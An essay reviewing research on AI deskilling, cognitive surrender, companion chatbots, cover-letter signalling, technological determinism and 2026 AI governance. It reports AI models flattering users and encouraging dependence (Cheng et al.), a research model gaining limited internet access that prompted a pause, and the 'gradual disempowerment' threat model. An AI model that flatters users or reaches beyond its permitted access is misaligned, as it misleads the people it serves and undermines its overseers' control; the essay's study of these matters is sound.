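The best evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced such software to compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

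The Polish study had no comparison group, so the patients or the working conditions might have changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also a lower rate than before it arrived. Either they had become so much worse at spotting adenomas in three months that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed.

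*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again after a planned removal. The seven fairly inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before using the software, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed (28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent).

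The Norwegian doctors seem to have handed over part of a task to AI without losing the skill. Six experienced doctors are too few to exclude a modest loss, but the results make a loss as large as the one in Poland unlikely. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are less certain. The doctors also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them alert.

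### Brain activity during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is a small study that has had far more attention than any of these. The researchers placed electrodes on the scalps of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. They measured connectivity, meaning how closely signals from different parts of the scalp are linked. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote unaided, which the researchers took as a sign of accumulating "cognitive debt".

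A published comment by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculates that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They point out that lower brain connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or motivation as well as less thinking. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tools, which counts against the idea that relying on any tool builds up a cognitive debt. It is also unsurprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. In the fourth session, participants wrote on topics they had already covered, so familiarity may have affected the results.

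Nataliya Kosmyna has been more cautious about her study than many of the people who cite it. She told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that it can't show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

### Accepting wrong answers

An assistant can also mislead people on a problem they could have solved themselves. In a classic puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this type. Some participants could consult an assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

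In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, people got 45.8 per cent of questions right without an AI assistant. With it, they got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed four out of five of the wrong answers it gave them. Their average confidence was also 12 points higher with the assistant, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced cognitive surrender but didn't eliminate it.

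The participants had good reason to trust the assistant, since the ChatGPT they used at home would rarely have been wrong as often as half the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the results to managers as evidence that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who did better on a reasoning test followed fewer. Participants who enjoy thinking hard also consulted AI less. That makes it harder to interpret a survey of 666 people, described in *PAUSE*, in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who are less fond of hard thinking may use AI more.

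### Does careful use protect people?

Sacasas's claim that careful use does not protect people looks too strong when applied to skill. The programmers who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI. In Liu's experiment, people who asked mostly for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, about the same as the control group, while people who asked mostly for answers solved 65 per cent. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT write their essays had lost their advantage a week later, but there were probably fewer than ten of them.

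All these people chose how to use the assistant, so their results could reflect differences between them rather than how they used it. Liu's groups had at least scored equally well on a test beforehand. The Turkish experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got which version. But pupils with the tutoring version didn't have to be careful, since it didn't give them the answer. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that works in a similar way, but students can turn it off, and those with an assignment due the next morning still prefer to ask for the answer.

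Better evidence supports his suspicion that people's confidence in their own care makes things worse, because people often misjudge AI's effects on them. The Turkish pupils who had the plain assistant did not think they had learned less. Pupils with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam, but they hadn't. People who don't notice a harm will find it hard to guard against it. The Middlebury students who used AI were an exception, as they guessed its effect on their scores quite accurately.

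Teachers' careless use of AI can also affect pupils. FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports on an experiment by Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish maths study, and his colleagues. Their draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, covers 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools in spring 2025. Sungu thinks that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little effort of their own, and that the results weren't good enough. If the finding holds up, it is an imposed transformation that pupils could not avoid by using AI wisely.

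### When the trade is worth making

Defenders of AI can reply to worries like Thamus's that people lose some skill with every tool they adopt, just as few drivers can harness a horse, and that the tool is usually worth the loss.

Shaw and Nave's figures support this reply better than the word "surrender" suggests. If the assistant answers a share *p* of the puzzles correctly, people who have it will score 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) on average, while people without it score 45.8. The assistant therefore raises the average score when *p* is above about 0.36, even if people follow it as uncritically as they did in the experiment. That threshold is higher for people who are good at puzzles. The rigged assistant, which was right about half the time, would have raised the average score from 46 to about 51. Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

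The reply fails when the person's job is to check the machine. In the experiment, people who consulted the assistant rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. If they checked 1,000 answers at those rates, and 950 were right, they would catch 10 of the 50 errors but reject about 70 correct answers. That would leave about 110 wrong, more than twice as many as without checking. Real checkers would probably reject fewer answers if the machine was nearly always right, so the total is only illustrative. But checking helps only if the checker can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in that skill.

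Pilots faced this problem earlier. Autopilot saves them effort on ordinary flights, but a pilot who never flies by hand is poorly prepared to take over when it fails. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots rely on it less for this reason.

Relying on a tool is also a bad trade when the skill it replaces is a step towards another one. An adult who forgets how to multiply fractions can use a phone, but a twelve-year-old who never learns will struggle with algebra. Professionals may face a similar problem. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and others in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A law firm could reasonably use such an assistant to develop its senior lawyers, but it would still need to work out how to train their successors.

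### Flattery and company

People can also come to depend on an assistant for approval. Weizenbaum's ELIZA could only listen to its users, but a modern assistant can take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and her colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They then compared flattering replies with franker ones in experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom talked to an assistant about a real quarrel of their own.

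People who got the flattering replies became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or mend the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the assistant more and were readier to use it again. Training on people's ratings already favours flattery, and these reactions give companies a commercial reason to keep some of it. Some of the harm falls on the friend who doesn't get an apology, who may never have used a chatbot. However, Cheng's team asked people about their intentions soon after they had read the replies or chatted, and "dependence" in the paper's title means their stated willingness to come back. Nobody has followed such quarrels for months to see how they ended.

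The evidence on companionship is more mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a companion chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. But loneliness also fell in the control group, and the analysis left out anyone who missed a day.

A longer trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. These choices had small and inconsistent effects on loneliness and dependence. Time spent with the chatbot was a much better predictor, and people who used it more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less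 sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, for ten minutes a day over three weeks with others who played word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social lives. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more.

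The 2026 experiment that applied the deactivation method to AI points the other way, since people who gave up AI became less lonely and saw more of others. Both results could be right if the effect depends on what time with AI replaces, as it did with television. Using AI for ten minutes a day takes little time away from friends, but someone who has chosen to talk to an assistant for two hours every evening would free far more time by stopping, and might spend some of it with other people.

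## Can a society choose? Determinism from Ellul to the AI debates of 2026

A person who gives up AI may have more free time in the evenings, but she can't stop other people from using it. If she is looking for work, her cover letter now competes with dozens that AI wrote, and employers have less reason to believe any of them.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how something like a cover letter can be informative. An action can show that a person is able, even if it is otherwise useless, as long as it costs able people less than it costs everyone else. Suppose an able programmer's work on a job is worth $200 to an employer and a weak programmer's is worth $100, and the employer can't tell them apart. A letter that engages with the details of the job takes $30 worth of the able programmer's time, because she understands the problem, but would take $120 worth of the weak one's.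 If employers pay $200 to people who send such a letter and $100 to people who don't, the letter earns either programmer an extra $100. That is worth it only for the able one, so only she sends a letter, and employers are right to trust it.

Then an assistant writes equally good letters for $1. Everyone sends one, so employers pay everyone the average, which is $150 if half the applicants are able.

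| What each programmer keeps | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able, uses the assistant | $170 | $149 |
| Able, still writes her own letters | $170 | $120 |
| Weak, uses the assistant | $100 | $149 |

The able programmer loses either way, but she loses less by using the assistant, so she uses it. Like the students who stayed on TikTok, she is making a sensible choice in a situation she would rather not be in. The two programmers together are $28 better off, because nobody spends much time on letters any more. Spence's theory allows for this gain, since signalling can waste effort. The example leaves out the harm done when the wrong person gets the job.

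Galdin and Silbert looked for this pattern in 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They had a language model score how closely each letter engaged with the job, and used click times to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer wrote more closely tailored letters, and applicants with higher-scoring letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting her price by $26. By 2024 that advantage had fallen to about $15, and higher scores no longer predicted better work. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63.

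Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers lost nothing overall, because lower pay made up for weaker hires. Real letters kept some of their value, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

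Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that wrote letters. Afterwards, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 70 per cent for letters from the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some applicants without the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers seem to have discounted everybody's letters, including those that applicants wrote themselves. Employers relied more on applicants' past reviews, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months they could observe.

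*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports experiments by Cowgill and others in which hirers and investors judged applicants 4 to 9 per cent less accurately once the applicants had ChatGPT. It suggests that employers could recover some of what application letters used to show by setting tests without AI. In theoretical work, Qian and Yu (*Screening AI-equipped applicants*, 2026) find that if applicants differ widely in how well they can polish an application, the best hiring rule is to nearly ignore what they write and judge them on qualifications and work history. Employers and platforms can adopt such a rule, though applicants cannot, and Qian and Yu would keep a second route open for some people it excludes.

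### Efficiency, momentum and dust

Cover letters on Freelancer.com became less informative without any collective decision to make them so. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak general account of changes like this in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant any method that people work out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including filing systems, propaganda and athletic training as well as machines. Ellul argued that once people can calculate which method is most efficient, they no longer have a choice. They appear to decide, but they only register the result, as a measuring instrument would, because anyone who prefers a less efficient method loses to those who don't.

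The weak point is that a method is efficient only for a particular purpose. The Mexican highways Illich described were efficient at moving freight between cities but very bad at getting a farmer and his pig to market. Somebody had to decide which kind of efficiency to pay for. Ellul denied being a fatalist. In the foreword to the American edition, he allowed that people might change course if enough of them noticed what was happening.

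The American economist Robert Heilbroner made a more limited case in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought technologies arrive in a fairly fixed order because each one depends on earlier knowledge and skills. Several people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time, and no society has gone straight from the hand-mill to the hydroelectric plant. He also thought a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. But he confined this determinism to a period of "high capitalism and low socialism", when markets had unleashed technical change and governments had few means of guiding it. On his view, determinism could stop holding once societies had better institutions.

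The historian Thomas Hughes traced how investment and habit make a technology hard to change, as Winner said. In a 1969 article he followed a group of German chemical engineers who had learned to run reactions at very high pressure. During the First World War they made ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. Afterwards their company had expensive plants and specialists with too little to do, so it put them to work on wood alcohol and then on making petrol from coal. Cheap oil ruined the market for that petrol. By 1933 the firm, by then part of IG Farben, had invested so much in the process that it agreed a deal in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price. Hughes called this pressure to continue "momentum". It came from plants, careers and debts that had accumulated through people's decisions.

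Hughes concluded that societies shape young technological systems, but that mature systems shape societies more than societies shape them. If so, social constructionists are right about the bicycle in 1880 and determinists are right about the car in 1960. Even a mature system can change direction after a big enough shock, as the American car industry did when petrol prices jumped in the 1970s.

Even if young systems are easier to change, acting early rarely works, for reasons David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built their lives around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars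 was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Dust was the problem the commissioners could see, and engineers soon dealt with it, but nobody in 1906 could have known to restrict cars to protect shops that would close in 1970.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct later without too much difficulty or expense, and to keep alternatives available. AI is only partly correctable in this sense. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, far faster than anyone could remove a motorway, but withdrawing a model doesn't restore employers' trust in letters. Pinero De Plaza (2026), in *AI is already here*, adds that newer technologies have tended to spread faster than older ones, so societies may have less time to influence AI before habits form around it.

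### Competition pushes people through the door

Momentum explains why people keep a technology they already have, but not why they adopt one they would rather do without. The medieval historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to enter. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a source of compulsion, which he described in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

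In Dafoe's theory, any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if a rival adopts it and gains an advantage, the group has to copy the rival or lose land, money or customers to it. Over time, the ways of life that survive are the ones that can support and defend themselves, whether or not anybody prefers them. People also anticipate this pressure, as when governments reform their armies before they lose a war. That makes the competition hard to see in any single decision.

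Dafoe's main case is Japan. From the early 1600s, and for about two hundred years, the Tokugawa shoguns kept gunmaking under central control, which helped keep the samurai at the top of society. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and its successors were sending people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan forgot how to make guns, since Japanese farmers kept using matchlocks to scare animals off their crops. But Japan could not match modern artillery and steam power, so it could do without them only until a foreign power arrived with them.

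His British example shows a milder pressure. Before the First World War, London got its electricity from dozens of small suppliers. Hughes thought this suited a country that valued local government, though it made power expensive. The First World War exposed the system's weaknesses, and in 1926 Parliament set up a board to build a national grid. Dafoe dates the change too late when he says that the Second World War forced it. The costs of war and industry largely explain why Britain built a grid, but not why Parliament made the board a public body while private companies went on supplying most Americans.

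The theory also implies that people have more choice when their rivals are far away, when the technology brings little advantage, and over years rather than centuries. The Old Order Amish decide as congregations which machines to allow, and many keep the telephone in a shed outside so that it doesn't interrupt family life. They can do this partly because the United States defends the land they live on. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters narrowly refused to let it open, and it has never run. Austria has plenty of hydroelectric power and neighbours who sell it electricity, so it gave up fairly little by refusing. Still, a rich industrial country has now turned down a major technology for almost fifty years, which Ellul's account would not lead anyone to expect.

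Dafoe thinks scale explains much of the quarrel with the social constructionists. Historians who study one design closely see people arguing and making choices, while those who compare whole civilisations see similar machines arriving in a similar order. He compares them to scientists studying water. Those who look at ripples explain them by wind and thrown stones and find it absurd that the moon could matter, but the moon is needed to explain the tides.

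This is a fair compromise, but Dafoe's theory is as hard to test as other kinds of determinism unless a researcher measures the competitive pressure before knowing the outcome. Dafoe may still be right that competition leaves no one a choice, but he now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build advanced AI.

### Who is doing the choosing

In a 2010 essay, the historian Leo Marx wrote that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." He thought people had turned a vague modern word into a cause, which saved them from arguing about what they wanted. Nathan Schneider's post *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”* applies this to AI. If people expect AI to solve the climate crisis or produce enough wealth to end poverty, they feel less need to do the political work themselves. Schneider thinks fear of a rogue AI can also distract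 them from that work. He asks his students to avoid the word "technology" and name the specific thing they mean.

G. Pascal Zachary, another historian, makes a similar complaint in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). His example is a video from October 2025 in which the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Zachary objects that Sanders describes AI as something that arrives from outside society and acts on it, and that people who think this way ask for guardrails without asking who decided what to build. The complaint is only partly fair. Sanders also called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich, so he thinks voters can decide who benefits.

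The belief that a technology is unavoidable can also help make it so. Dotson (2015) argues that people learn this belief from everyday experience. Zachary's best illustration is the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The project grew out of that warning, and its scientists worked to beat Germany. Germany never made a sustained attempt, so the pressure on the Americans came more from what they believed about the competition than from the competition itself.

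Dafoe's theory can account for this, since he says that people act on the threats they expect. But it matters a great deal for policy, because a government can't wish a real rival away, but it can use spies, inspectors or a treaty to find out whether a suspected one exists. Dafoe worries that reformers who overestimate their freedom will waste their effort on changes the system resists. The constructionists worry that people who underestimate their freedom won't attempt change at all. Zachary falls somewhere between the two. He agrees with Winner that scholars have not noticed how far their theories are from what nearly everyone else believes about runaway technology, and he asks them to take determinism more seriously.

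### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system attacked anyone and each one did what its owner asked. Many other warnings about AI involve a system that turns against people.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting or shopping, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

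In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies grow and ship coffee because people with wages want to drink it. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, wages shrink, and ordinary buyers have less influence on what companies produce. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, so they tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies and had automated police might need its citizens even less. Even harmful ideologies have been limited by their need for living followers.

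People would have chances to notice and resist, so the argument depends on why they might fail. One reason, from Dafoe, is that a firm or army that insists on human decisions loses to one that doesn't. Another is that the obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the loss might be comfortable, since people could be richer than ever while their share of the economy, and their say in it, shrank towards nothing.

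*Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AI will come to do nearly all human work. The argument needs this assumption because a society that still needed a third of its workers would have to bargain with them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Nothing in 2026 suggests that progress is about to stop, but the disempowerment argument needs it to continue until machines can replace soldiers, nurses and plumbers as well as programmers.

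It also assumes that people lose influence when others stop needing their work. Pensioners don't fit this assumption easily, since most do no paid work and governments still court their votes. Nor does Norway, which was already a settled democracy when it began producing oil in the 1970s and put much of the revenue into a public fund without becoming less democratic. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its workers and their taxes, and that pensioners live in societies that need their children. No state has ever been able to do without almost all of its people, so we can't settle the matter from history. But the examples suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a good deal.

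Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence before it goes too far, for instance by tracking how much economic output comes from AI and how many big corporate decisions people still make. These measurements would ease Collingridge's dilemma a little, because people could spot a problem while it was still fairly easy to fix.

### How concentrated is AI?

Kulveit and colleagues worry about influence passing from people to machines, while other critics expect it to pass to a handful of companies. If only the richest laboratories could build strong models, AI would resemble the technologies that Winner thought require central authority.

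Downloadable models are the best evidence against this. Anyone with suitable computers can run one, and its maker can't switch it off or change it overnight. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models that companies sell access to. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. It would be hard for any company to keep a monopoly on what models can do if a free model with similar abilities follows within about three months.

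The gap is probably wider than that, because Raschka compared publicly available models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every six months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long as the leader's. If the length doubles every three months, that model can handle tasks only half as long.

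A company that can download a model may still be unable to use it on a large scale. Running thousands of AI agents at once takes chips and electricity, which most firms rent from a few providers. The makers of downloadable models are also mostly large companies, and they can stop publishing them at any time. ChatGPT has a billion users, an advantage that rivals don't get by downloading a model. The claim that AI concentrates power is therefore weak for models and stronger for data centres and customers. Governments have long regulated that kind of power through competition law and public ownership, as with Britain's publicly owned electricity grid in the past.

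### Pauses, ballots and the race

People who believe nobody can slow AI down can cite plenty of evidence. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in an interview for the Council that American policymakers face a trilemma. They want to stay ahead of China, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public, but measures that help with one of these goals can hinder another.

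Yet OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and says there that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

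The pauses show that competition leaves a company some room to stop, but not how much. Each lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI chose to pause on its own, then resumed work with new safeguards. Dafoe's theory allows for such delays, since he claims only that rivals punish restraint eventually. Stronger evidence against it would be a leading company that stopped for a year, watched a rival overtake it and still didn't restart.

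Companies could hold out for longer if they stopped together, but that carries a legal risk. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an unlawful deal between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Competition between these companies is partly under political control, since legislators wrote the laws that require it and could write an exception for safety. They can't do the same for competition between the United States and China, because limiting that would take an agreement that both governments could check.

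The clearest refusals of 2026 came from voters. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

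A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, so a few refusals mostly move data centres around. Dozens of refusals could raise the cost of building and slow the industry, especially if whole states followed. But opponents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and polluted air. Like the dust on the untarred roads, these were real problems that people could see and that a company could fix, with its own power station or a better cooling system. None of the measures dealt with what AI does to a cover letter, and it is hard to see how a town could have put that on a ballot.
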